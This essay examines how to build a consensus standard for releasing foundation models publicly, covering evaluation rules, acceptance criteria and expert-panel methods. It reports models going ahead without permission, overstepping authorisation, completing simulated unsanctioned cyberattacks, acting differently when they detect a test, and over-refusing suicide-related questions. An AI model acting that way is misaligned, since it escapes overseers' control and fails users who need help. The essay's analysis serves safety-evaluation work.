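# Building a consensus standard for judging whether a foundation model is safe to release to the general public

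## What a release standard has to decide

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on foundation models. Before a developer releases a model to the general public, it tests the model, and someone has to judge whether the results are good enough. At present, each company judges largely by its own rules. A consensus standard would replace those rules with published criteria and methods, developed through a process that seeks general agreement and addresses objections.

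OpenAI faced one of these judgements in September 2026. After internal tests, it dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within scope and authorisation, or in how it communicated with users about its work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking permission, and describes a trade-off between persistence on hard tasks and restraint. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave the model as an example of holding back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards".

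Jain gave no figure for the release threshold. Outsiders cannot tell from her statement how often the model overstepped, what rate would have been tolerable, or whether a competitor with the same results would have gone ahead with a release. The people making such a decision would need a shared standard that specifies which version of the system to test, for which harms, under what conditions, and what result permits release.

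### The model and the product

An evaluation is a planned procedure for gathering evidence about what a model can do or how it behaves. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its output or limiting who may use it. Deployment means putting a model to use. OpenAI distinguishes internal deployment, where its own employees use a model, from external deployment, where outside people and organisations get access. Release to the general public is the widest form of external deployment.

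Most of the public uses a model only as part of a larger system. *Under the radar?* (2024), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, includes a diagram of the usual parts. A classifier screens the user's prompt before the model receives it, another screens the output before the user sees it, and the system may pass part of the request to a calculator, a search engine or another tool. The developer also writes a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's prompt) and sets rules on who may use which features. If the developer changes any of these, the same trained model can produce a different spread of outputs.

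So a test result applies only to the particular combination of parts that was tested, and it is easily misapplied to another. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested that model, the predecessor of the withheld one, on simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. Because the tasks were simulated and AISI ran them without OpenAI's standard safeguards, the figure does not measure the share of ChatGPT sessions that end in an attack.

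Testing a model without safeguards shows how much harmful behaviour the safeguards have to prevent, and roughly what happens if somebody gets past them. For an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, the bare model may be all that the developer controls, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that even a downstream user's fine-tuning (further training on a specialised dataset) can override built-in safety features. Testing the finished product matters because it is what the public will use. A standard probably has to require both tests, with each result labelled. It also has to cover changes to the product after release, since a developer can loosen a filter or add a tool without training a new model.

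### Testing rules, reporting rules and acceptance criteria

People in this field use "standard" to mean three different things. Testing rules specify how to run an evaluation, including the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring. Reporting rules specify what the developer or evaluator must disclose about the evaluation. An acceptance criterion specifies which result is good enough for release.

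*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of common testing rules. It ran 24 prominent language models through the same five benchmarks, covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. The paper was a response to a field in which, by its count, researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but as of March 2024 developers and others had used only 12 of them to evaluate state-of-the-art models. A common test set makes models comparable, but a ranking doesn't establish which are safe enough to release, since even the safest of the 24 may be too dangerous, or even the least safe may be fine.

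Reporting rules have gone further, and in some places they are law. OpenAI (2026) explains in its Frontier Governance Framework how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Several evaluation organisations have also adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations and includes questions on the conditions of the work and on conflicts of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) gives an example of AEF-1 in use. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to evaluate Astra and that it had received four. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often requires 20 business days or more. The disclosure made the shortfall public, but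 a disclosure rule doesn't settle whether four days was too few to justify a release.

AISI's figures show the same gap more clearly. If every expert accepted its scenarios, scoring and way of reporting, they would agree on the results: 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI had tried on a smaller set of tests. They could still disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra passes.

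If a new model must be no worse than the one before it, GPT-6 Astra fails, because it carried out the attack between four and five times as often as Sol. If a model must never carry out the attack, even in simulation, Sol fails too and only GPT-5.5 passes. GPT-5.5's zero is weak evidence because it comes from a small sample. If the smaller set had held 50 independent runs (a number made up for illustration), zero attacks would still be consistent with a true rate of nearly 6%. If the finished product must stop the attack with its safeguards on, these figures can't show whether any of the models passes. Each of these rules is defensible, so experts could agree on every number and still disagree about the release.

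Another weakness of the "no worse than before" rule is that a higher score may not mean a safer model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, conceded in a November 2026 research post that its claims of improved safety from one model to the next refer to higher scores on "a set of evals someone built". Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports an example from the same post. A model that refuses every question touching on suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a user in crisis who needed support or a way to reach human help. The people writing a standard therefore have to agree that a higher score on a test is better before they can decide how high it must be.

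Companies have their own acceptance criteria, mostly qualitative ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework leaves it to them to judge what is sufficient. The thresholds also cover only some risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the tracked categories as biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, whereas Jain's stated reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra were about overstepping authority and communicating badly with users. The decision to withhold it therefore seems to have rested on criteria other than those thresholds.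 By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the 2025 wording may not last.

The online post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic report their tests for dangerous capabilities. The companies conclude that their models are safe enough, but the models often seem to perform well on these tests, and the companies usually don't explain why the results still indicate safety. An acceptance criterion fixed in advance would provide that explanation, or at least give critics something specific to dispute.

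### Safety as tolerable risk

The older practice of product safety suggests that better measurement can't settle the matter. ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that write standards for most manufactured goods, publish Guide 51 for committees drafting safety standards. Its third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The British Standards Institution's entry for *PD ISO/IEC GUIDE 51:2014* (2014) lists this edition as current, although the catalogue record for ISO/IEC (2014) shows it under periodical review since October 2024. ISO/IEC (1990) had already defined safety in similar terms, as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm".

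The guide also defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm, and tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Tests can inform an estimate of probability, and perhaps of severity, but they cannot determine the tolerable level, because that depends on what people are willing to accept, in exchange for what, and in which setting. Two panels could therefore read the same evaluation of GPT-6 Astra correctly and reach opposite verdicts.

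The guide lists several things that can determine the tolerable level of risk, including society's values, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, suitability for purpose, and cost-effectiveness. The level should be reviewed when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement affordable. It also depends on where the product is used. An employer can train and supervise people in ways that nobody can at home, and some consumers face greater risk because of age, literacy or health. By that reasoning, a cyber-capable model could be tolerable when used by vetted security staff but intolerable as a free phone app.

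The guide advises drafters to avoid the word "safe" because the public tends to hear it as a promise of protection from all hazards. It recommends naming the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" for "safety helmet". A release standard that followed this advice would state which harms it covers and what level of risk it accepts for each, instead of certifying a model as safe.

The guide also ranks inherently safe design above guards, and guards above information for users, because even a well-designed guard can fail and people may ignore instructions. Applied to AI, this ranking puts what the developer trains into the model ahead of the filters around it, and both ahead of a usage policy. The analogy is loose, since attackers can sometimes prompt a model to act against its training, but it is another argument for looking at results with the safeguards off.

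The guide's procedure begins with a product's likely users and intended use, then moves to reasonably foreseeable misuse. Foundation models fit this procedure badly because their uses vary so much. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasts paracetamol, whose millions of uniform tablets share intended uses and defined risks, with AI systems, whose deployments may each differ from the last. The guide also has drafters decide whether the standards committee or the manufacturer will carry out the risk assessment. In AI, manufacturers have mostly done it so far. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* noted in November 2026 that developers still do much of the testing in-house.

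### From shared practices to the limits of testing

In 2023 the Partnership on AI, which brings together industry, civil society and academia, made an early attempt at common ground with *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. A developer picks one of three model types, from narrow tools to frontier systems, and one of four kinds of release, from closed development to open access. The website then lists baseline and recommended practices. For a specialised model with open weights, the baseline includes testing for intended and foreseeable unintended uses, and disclosing the methods, results and limitations. It also includes setting up processes to define "when a model should not be released", so the guidance leaves developers to set their own criterion for release.

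The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from companies, evaluation firms, universities and civil society between January and April 2024, and found no consensus on what "evaluation" meant. Some interviewees meant tests of the model and its outputs, while others included studies of a deployed system's effects on users or society. Two thought evaluations were part of auditing, and two thought auditing was part of evaluation. A developer's promise to "evaluate" a model before release therefore commits it to quite different things depending on which meaning is used. The interviewees did agree that no single method gives a complete assessment, and the institute concluded that current evaluations could not by themselves establish whether a model was safe to release.

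Agreement on method has grown since then. Government testing institutes have agreed on some shared practices through their International Network, and an industry standards body is being planned. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 guest post on the OECD's AI site, describes an emerging consensus, though the consensus is about the problem, which is that tests often fail to predict how models perform in the real world.

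Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR in September 2026 that it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each widening of scope, from a model to a system to several interacting agents, adds sources of variance. "It's a mess," she said. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in contexts where they believe nobody is watching. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that evaluators have to work out how a model that has recognised a test would act without one.

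None of them concluded that testing is useless. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, counted evaluation results among the best evidence available on these models' safety. Mallen thought there was now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

Testing gives weaker support for releasing a model than for withholding it. If a model oversteps its authority in a test, we know it can do so, at least under those conditions (AISI cautioned that awareness of the simulation may have influenced some of what it saw). But a test in which nothing goes wrong shows only that this test did not bring the behaviour out, and the public will try many things that the testers did not.

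## Bringing a panel of experts to agreement

Experts can disagree about how much weight to give the same clean test result. A consensus standard needs a way to turn their separate judgements into agreed criteria. One common tool is the Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts rate a list of items anonymously, see how the group answered, and may then revise their ratings.

In a 2026 Delphi study of AI evaluation, 121 participants in four groups rated 32 evaluation practices over two rounds, and 27 of the practices reached consensus, according to the organisers' announcement. That is a lot of agreement for a field in which practitioners interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2024 could not agree on what "evaluation" meant. How much it helps with a release decision depends on what the practices were and how the organisers defined consensus, and Delphi organisers make most of those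 choices before anyone votes.

### From choosing a panel to publishing the result

The 2026 study probably came from Evals-Consensus, an initiative whose own Delphi matches it in date and method. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), an issue of a monthly newsletter, describes the project as a pre-registered protocol, meaning the organisers put their method on record before collecting answers. They wanted participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice, and the newsletter encouraged readers to propose themselves. An open call like this reaches people the organisers don't know of, but those who care enough about shared evaluation practices to volunteer are probably friendlier to them than those who ignored the call.

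A panel needs items to rate, and *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to collect candidates. The team looked for papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed practices or reporting standards for AI evaluation, found 748 and kept 52. Two reviewers then extracted 730 recommendations from those 52. The recommendations also went into a Delphi study already under way. It was probably the Evals-Consensus one, since one of the paper's authors lists Evals Consensus as an affiliation and another, David Manheim, is listed as head of methodology at "AI Evaluation Consensus" in the show notes of the Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*.

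If it was the same study, the drafters reduced 730 recommendations to 32 practices. The panel votes only on what the drafters produce. A precise recommendation can become vague when the drafters merge it with broader ones, and a concern that nobody has written a paper about may never be put to a vote. To catch such concerns, some Delphi studies open with a round in which panellists respond to a written scenario in their own words, and the organisers turn the responses into statements for the next round.

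Panel members can rate draft items on a simple numeric scale. For *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), a reporting guideline for studies that analyse publication data, participants scored 32 draft items from 1 to 9. Scores of 1 to 3 meant essential, 4 to 6 preferable and 7 to 9 non-essential. The choice of criteria matters a good deal, though. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a Delphi on European AI policy, had participants rate feasibility and desirability as well as importance. Ratings on these criteria could easily differ in a release standard. Evaluators might rate 20 business days of outside testing as highly desirable while developers call it infeasible, and a single score for importance would not separate the two opinions.

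The organisers then report the results to the panel. In *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (2026), a Delphi on robots that help remove blood clots, the organisers kept panellists anonymous and told them what percentage had agreed on each question still open. They dropped any question that had reached 80% agreement. The GLOBAL panel worked the same way and did not revisit items settled in the first round. This saves panellists some work, but if one of them raises a serious objection in the first round to an item with 85% support, the others have no chance to change their votes after reading it.

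Most people don't change their ratings much between rounds. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) includes a Delphi study in which experts rated 48 statements about teaching and learning, and 87.8% of individual ratings stayed the same between the second and third rounds. The panel had reached consensus on 29 statements by the end of the second round, and it reached consensus on two more in the third, after the organisers added concrete examples. The extra round seems to have helped mainly by clarifying those two statements.

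At the end the organisers apply a consensus rule, and there are many to choose from. GLOBAL required 80% agreement, although its paper notes that 75% is the common choice, so an item with 77% would fail there and pass in many other studies. The 272-expert *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was stricter for some of its questions, requiring at least 90% of ratings within one point of the median and over 60% exactly on it. Other studies use the content validity ratio. If $n$ of $N$ panellists call an item essential, the ratio is

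$$\mathrm{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

which gives 1 when everyone does, 0 when exactly half do, and −1 when nobody does.

The education study used the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the ratings. This measure can miss strong disagreement from a minority. If 80 of 100 panellists give an item a 9 and the other 20 give it a 1, the middle half of the ratings are all 9s, so the interquartile range is zero, just as it would be if all 100 had given it a 9.

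That is a good reason to publish the dissent along with the verdict: the spread of ratings, each group's results, and the objectors' reasons. For tests of individual models, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, similarly asks AI companies to let outside evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees. Researchers often omit such information. A Hindustan Times column, *Human gold standards are built, not given*, cites an analysis of 284 papers in which people judged long AI-written texts. More than half didn't report whether the judges agreed, and fewer than a third explained how disagreements were resolved.

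### Three ways to define consensus

In a Delphi study, a panel reaches consensus when its ratings meet a numerical threshold. Consensus means something different in two other methods, and either could lead the same panel to a different release standard.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method in the 1980s to judge when a medical procedure is worth doing. The organisers review the evidence and write a long list of scenarios, each describing a type of patient and a treatment. A small panel, traditionally nine people, rates each scenario from 1 (very inappropriate) to 9 (very appropriate). The members first rate the scenarios alone, then meet to see the distribution of the anonymous ratings, discuss the scenarios they disagree on, and rate again.

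The method doesn't push panelists to agree. A treatment is considered appropriate if its median rating is 7 to 9 and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3, but the scenario counts as uncertain if the panel disagrees. The classic definition of disagreement on a panel of nine is at least three ratings between 1 and 3 and at least three between 7 and 9. If six members rate a scenario 8 and three rate it 2, it counts as uncertain despite its median of 8.

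This method fits the release problem fairly well because it asks for a verdict on a concrete case. A panel might rate the release of a free chatbot that, with its safeguards on, completes an unsanctioned cyberattack in 1% of simulated runs. The next scenario might lower the rate to 0.1%, and another might keep it at 1% but limit access to vetted security staff. The attack rate at which ratings change from "appropriate" to "uncertain" would give the organisers something close to an acceptance criterion. One difficulty is the number of scenarios, since four attack rates, three kinds of audience and two levels of safeguard make 24 for a single harm. The panel would also need to understand what a simulated attack rate means for the public, which is in dispute.

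Standards committees use a third definition. ISO/IEC Guide 2, the shared vocabulary of the international standards bodies, defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. This need not mean unanimity, but the committee must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

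So a committee chair has to weigh objections as well as count them. A sustained, serious objection from one important interest may prevent consensus, even though objections from twenty members who later drop them do not. ISO also holds ballots, and a draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating national members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. But the committee is supposed to have reached general agreement through discussion before the ballot.

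The great advantage of a committee over a questionnaire is that its members can argue about an item and rewrite it until the objectors accept it. Committees can also be quick, at least on a small scale. In December 2025, the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, brought together 30 experts for two days to agree on a vocabulary for evaluating generative AI applications, produce a playbook and set a basic standard. But committee members are not anonymous, so a junior researcher may hesitate to contradict a famous one. Companies that can afford to send staff to every meeting also get more chances to argue. The definition of consensus does not settle who counts as an "important part" of the interests concerned, so someone has to decide, which is a bigger worry if industry controls the standards body.

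### One vote under several rules

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the rule. A panel of 120 people votes on this item: "A developer may run the release tests itself, provided that it publishes its methods and results."

| Group | Members | In favour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Company staff | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| Civil society | 20 | 9 | 45% |
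| Government officials | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Whole panel | 120 | 96 | 80% |

The item just reaches an 80% threshold. It also passes a rule requiring at least two groups to be above 70%, since three are. But it fails a rule requiring every group to reach 50%, because civil society is at 45%.

Nobody's opinion changed between these verdicts. If the organisers picked the rule after seeing the table, they could choose the result, so they should put the rule on record beforehand.

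Using the overall percentage is a serious problem here because researchers and company staff hold 90 of the 120 seats, or 75%. If they all voted in favour, an item would meet the 75% threshold that many Delphi studies use, even if every panellist from civil society and the government voted against it. Requiring more than 70% support in two groups doesn't help, since researchers and company staff can meet that requirement by themselves.

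One way to avoid this is to give each group equal weight. The average of the four group shares is 75%, so the item would miss the 80% threshold. The drawback is that one official's vote would count as much as five researchers' votes.

Requiring at least half of every group to support an item protects minorities more directly, but it lets a few votes decide the outcome. One more vote from civil society would bring that group to exactly 50% and the item would pass. Six of the ten officials could block an item, although they make up 5% of the panel. A small group's views may also differ from those of the people it represents. Suppose that 60% of all officials support an item and the organisers pick ten at random. There is about a 17% chance that fewer than five of the ten support it, in which case the item fails even though most officials support it. With 50 officials, the chance that fewer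 than half support it falls to about 6%.

For a standard about risks to the public, requiring a minimum level of agreement within every group still seems better, provided the groups are big enough. The people who bear a risk may have few seats on the panel, so the others could outvote them under an overall percentage. But I don't expect every organiser to accept the extra recruiting, and with groups of ten, whether a divisive item passes depends largely on chance.

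A committee working under Guide 2 would look at the same table and ask what the eleven civil-society objectors want. Perhaps they don't trust a company to test its own model. The committee might then amend the item to require an outside evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests, and see whether the objectors accept it. If they don't, the chair has to decide whether self-testing is a "substantial issue". It looks like one to me, so under Guide 2's definition there would be no consensus yet, despite the 80%.

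### What experts have agreed on so far

The 27 practices in the 2026 Delphi study cover how to do evaluations. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that Evals-Consensus launched its first guidance after a public consultation and a Delphi study, together with a public statement signed by individuals and organisations around the world. The guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining and using evaluations, and for reporting their results. These are testing and reporting rules, in the terms of the previous section, so a developer could follow all of them and still have an alarming model.

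A Korean Delphi study on language models in health care, published in 2025, addressed safety more directly. Of its 84 items, 52 passed the study's validity test, but the experts remained divided on the risks and on the criteria for using the models safely.

The two results, 84% of items against 62%, do not show that procedure is easier to agree on than safety, because the studies had different panels, items and consensus rules. Organisers can also raise their success rate by dropping contentious items before the first round. In the Korean study, experts remained split on questions about safe use, but the study covers one field in one country and predates the models of 2026.

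Government institutes have left the same gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies that test AI, published a best-practice document in July 2026 that leaves out the interpretation of results (NAAIMES, 2026). The document also excludes red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and evaluations of agents, although it says many of its practices apply to agents as well. GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks came from tests of an agent, so the document does not cover the kind of result that a release panel would most want help with.

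Agreement on procedure is also incomplete. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out what the network's members had agreed on and which questions they had left open. They had not agreed on a template for reports.

Agreement on safety may be missing because experts have tried to say what result is good enough and failed, or because the organisers of these projects chose an easier subject and hardly anyone has asked the experts properly. These explanations call for different responses. The network's document fits both, because experts don't vote on a topic that is out of scope. The Korean result weakly supports the first. Having a panel rate concrete release scenarios would help to distinguish between the two explanations, since its members would have to commit to numbers.

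### How agreement can mislead

The panel may leave out the people the model affects. Going by the February newsletter's description, Evals-Consensus sought only professional groups. Professionals are the right people to ask whether a test needs more runs, but it is much less clear that they should decide how often a chatbot may give dangerous advice to a teenager, since ISO and IEC's guide on product safety ties tolerable risk to the values of society. Users also know things that experts don't, so someone who has turned to a chatbot in a crisis might propose an item that no evaluator had thought of.

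Adding a few members of the public to a panel of specialists wouldn't fix this, because they could lose every vote or defer to the specialists on technical items they haven't had time to understand. A separate group with its own floor would have more influence. It might also make sense to have evaluators settle how to measure a harm while a broader panel considers how much of it is tolerable.

Vague wording can hide disagreement. Nearly everyone will support "Developers should test a model adequately before release," but a company may take "adequately" to mean four days of outside testing, while an evaluator may take it to mean a month. Both endorse the statement and the organisers record agreement, but the argument resumes as soon as somebody has to apply the standard.

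The Hindustan Times column gives the example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer marks the answer correct because the eligibility rules are right, while another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would miss the deadline. The reviewers could disagree in this way even if both had agreed beforehand to the rule "answers must be correct".

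Organisers can guard against this by attaching an example to every item and asking panellists to apply the item to it. In the education study, two statements gained consensus after concrete examples were added, which suggests that examples sometimes resolve disagreements that were only about wording. But support may collapse if the organisers replace "acceptably rare" with "fewer than one in a million conversations". It would be useful to find this out before publishing the standard, though organisers who hope to announce a consensus have an incentive not to check.

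Pressure to conform is harder to detect. Anonymity protects panellists from an angry boss, but the percentages still show what the majority thinks, and people who feel unsure may drift towards it. The column describes a related effect in a controlled experiment, where crowdworkers who saw an AI's suggestion before doing subjective labelling tasks became more confident and moved their labels towards the suggestion, but didn't get any faster. The analogy is loose, since experts on a Delphi panel have already given a rating before they see the group's. In the education study, 87.8% of ratings didn't change, which also suggests that most panellists resist the pressure, or at least don't bother to change their ratings.

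Panelists can also leave instead of conforming. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) ran six rounds with a panel that began with 60 experts, and between 46% and 70% took part in each round. The fourth round ended with 98% agreement on a catalogue of testing mistakes, but only 53% of the panel took part, or about 32 people if it still had 60 members. The others may have been busy, or they may have given up on a project they disagreed with. In the European policy Delphi, 22 experts answered the first round and 19 the second, but there were 29 different people, so only 12 can have answered both. A shift in the group's average between those rounds could come from new people as easily as from changed minds.

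Organisers can check with little effort whether a panel reached agreement because dissenters left or gave in to the majority. They can compare the first-round ratings of panellists who stayed with those of panellists who left, and report how many people changed their votes towards the majority and how many away from it. They can also ask people who changed their votes to give a reason. If most cite an argument, the feedback probably worked as intended.

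*Governing rapid technological change* offers a different remedy, a Policy Delphi, which uses the rounds to bring out disagreement instead of seeking agreement. The organisers used the first round to look for the issues on which the experts differed most, such as the risks of AI and the gaps in EU rules, and graded the results as high, medium or low consensus. For questions about tolerable risk, this may reflect the experts' views more honestly than a pass mark for agreement. A standards body could learn, for example, that the panel had split between a limit of one in a thousand and one in a million, and why. It would still have to choose a limit, and it couldn't attribute that choice to the experts.

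The mistake most likely to matter in practice is confusing agreement on how to test a model with agreement that the model is safe. Suppose a company truthfully announces that it tested its new model "in line with international expert consensus". Many readers will think international experts consider the model safe, when the experts agreed only on how to run and report the tests and may never have seen the model.

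Even if the panel really agreed that a model is safe, that agreement would be evidence only in proportion to what the panel knew. According to the column, five reviewers who share a misunderstanding will agree very consistently. If all the experts had studied the same flawed test, adding a hundred more who had studied it would make the consensus look stronger but no more likely to be right.

### The case for a minimum floor

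A standard that covers only procedure can still do a lot of good, because current practice is poor. Reuel and colleagues applied their reporting scheme to about 100,000 published results from 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report lacked at least one basic setting another team would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so there was no second result to compare.

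Experts can't sensibly argue about whether a 5% failure rate is tolerable unless they know how the developer measured it. It might come from one attempt per question or from the best of ten. A rule that makes developers disclose this would let experts argue about the same number, even if they still disagree about how much risk is tolerable. It also lets outsiders object to a release without settling what "safe" means, since a developer that skipped an agreed practice has to explain why.

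Companies may treat the standard's minimum as all they need to do. Practices that clear a high threshold for agreement tend to be those few people object to, and a company that has met all 27 may also use its compliance to deflect questions about the results. The standard could reduce this risk by requiring developers to state, next to any claim of compliance, that the practices contain no acceptance criterion. The published document could also include the five practices that fell short, marked as contested, so that readers don't assume they were judged unimportant.

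A minimum standard also has to be used before it can help anyone. In late September 2026, about three months after the newsletter reported the launch of the Evals-Consensus guidance, NPR found that outside evaluators were still working without a uniform set of rules.

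## Describing a public that cannot be listed in advance

Even if all evaluators followed the same rules, they would still have to decide whose use of a model their tests should imitate. The deployment population is everyone who will use the model or be affected by its use, together with the purposes and settings of that use. By 2025 about 10% of the world's adults were using ChatGPT, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*, and nobody could have listed in advance what they would ask it.

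A segment is a part of that population with its own rate of harm, such as minors or the speakers of one language. A model can be safe for most segments and dangerous for one, so a test with the wrong mix of people can give misleading results.

### What a developer doesn't know before release

Even a developer with an existing product knows its public only roughly. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* announced what the company called the largest study to date of consumer use of the chatbot. Quartz reported that the researchers estimated gender by comparing users' names with reference datasets, leaving out names that were ambiguous or missing from the datasets. Users reported their own ages. Among those who gave an age, adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages, but that group would also include a 15-year-old who claimed to be 19.

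What people ask can change quickly. In June 2024, 53% of ChatGPT use had nothing to do with work, and a year later the figure was 73%. Tech.co suggests that existing users may have started using a work tool in their private lives, or that different people may have started using it. The percentages don't show which explanation is right, and a safety team would want to know because new people may bring new vulnerabilities.

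Some sensitive uses are rare but can still cause a large share of the harm. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reports that 1.9% of conversations in the OpenAI study were about relationships, feelings and personal reflections, a share the company's researchers called "fairly small". The newspaper also notes rising concern about people who developed potentially harmful thoughts after long hours with chatbots.

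The mix of languages people use with a model also changes. In June 2026, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest increases in active ChatGPT users among languages with over a million users, according to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* also found that countries with low adoption were gradually catching up in the second quarter of 2026. A team that had picked its test languages a year earlier by number of users might well have left out all three.

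A model can also harm people who never use it. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing workplace tasks on ChatGPT, and an error in a medical record can hurt a patient who may not know that anyone used a chatbot. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes how medical staff adopted speech-to-text tools to transcribe consultations, and researchers then found racial commentary, violent rhetoric and imaginary treatments in the records.

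The tools a chatbot can use also affect how risky a request is. "Clear out my old emails" is harmless if the chatbot can only write text, but risky if it has access to the inbox. Users keep connecting new tools after release, and they become more ambitious with practice. Search Engine Journal reports that in a small sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, people sent about 50% more messages a day after six months and tried twice as many different tasks. So the deployment population can change even if nobody joins or leaves.

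### Products with a stated scope

Makers of other risky products avoid much of this difficulty by stating what the product is for. A medicine has an indication, the condition for which a regulator has approved it, so the company can run its trials on patients with that condition. Doctors sometimes prescribe it for something else, but they can tell from the label that they are doing so.

ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, defines an automated car's operational design domain as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function" (ISO, 2022). The conditions may concern place, time, the surroundings or the car itself. For example, a carmaker could restrict a system to motorways in dry weather, test it in those conditions, and build the car so that the system won't engage in any others.

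The standard distinguishes six levels of driving automation, from none to full, and only the highest, Level 5, has an unlimited domain. A general chatbot on public release resembles a Level 5 car because the developer offers it to nearly everyone for nearly any use.

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the lack of such a domain has made the safety of general models "intractable" to evaluate, because they have so many applications. She proposes defining one by describing the use of an AI system under five headings: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or language, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through combinations of these and ask what could go wrong in each. One of her examples combines human health, race and training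 data, and the hazard is a skin-cancer classifier that misses tumours on non-white skin.

Khlaaf's lists contain 17 fields of application and 19 protected characteristics, which make 323 pairs even without the other headings. She wants a separate assessment of a general model for each intended use, and doesn't expect assessors to cover every conceivable task. She points out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not "generic" vehicles.

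Assessing a model for a specific use works for a hospital that wants to summarise discharge letters, but it is harder to apply to a free phone app. The developer could run hundreds of assessments. It could instead declare a few intended uses and call the rest out of scope, but the public would still use the app for the rest.

Declaring a model's scope does not by itself keep the model within it. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether language models set up for a specific purpose refuse requests outside it. All of them, even the strongest, fell far short of reliability. Extra instructions that steered the model back to the question or to its system prompt substantially improved refusals. A developer can therefore narrow a chatbot's scope to some extent, but a standard should require evidence that the limit holds before giving credit for it.

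### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448 is worth borrowing from because it covers cars that cause harm even though nothing in them has broken. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. Most harm from chatbots probably happens in a similar way, when the software runs as designed but produces a dangerous answer.

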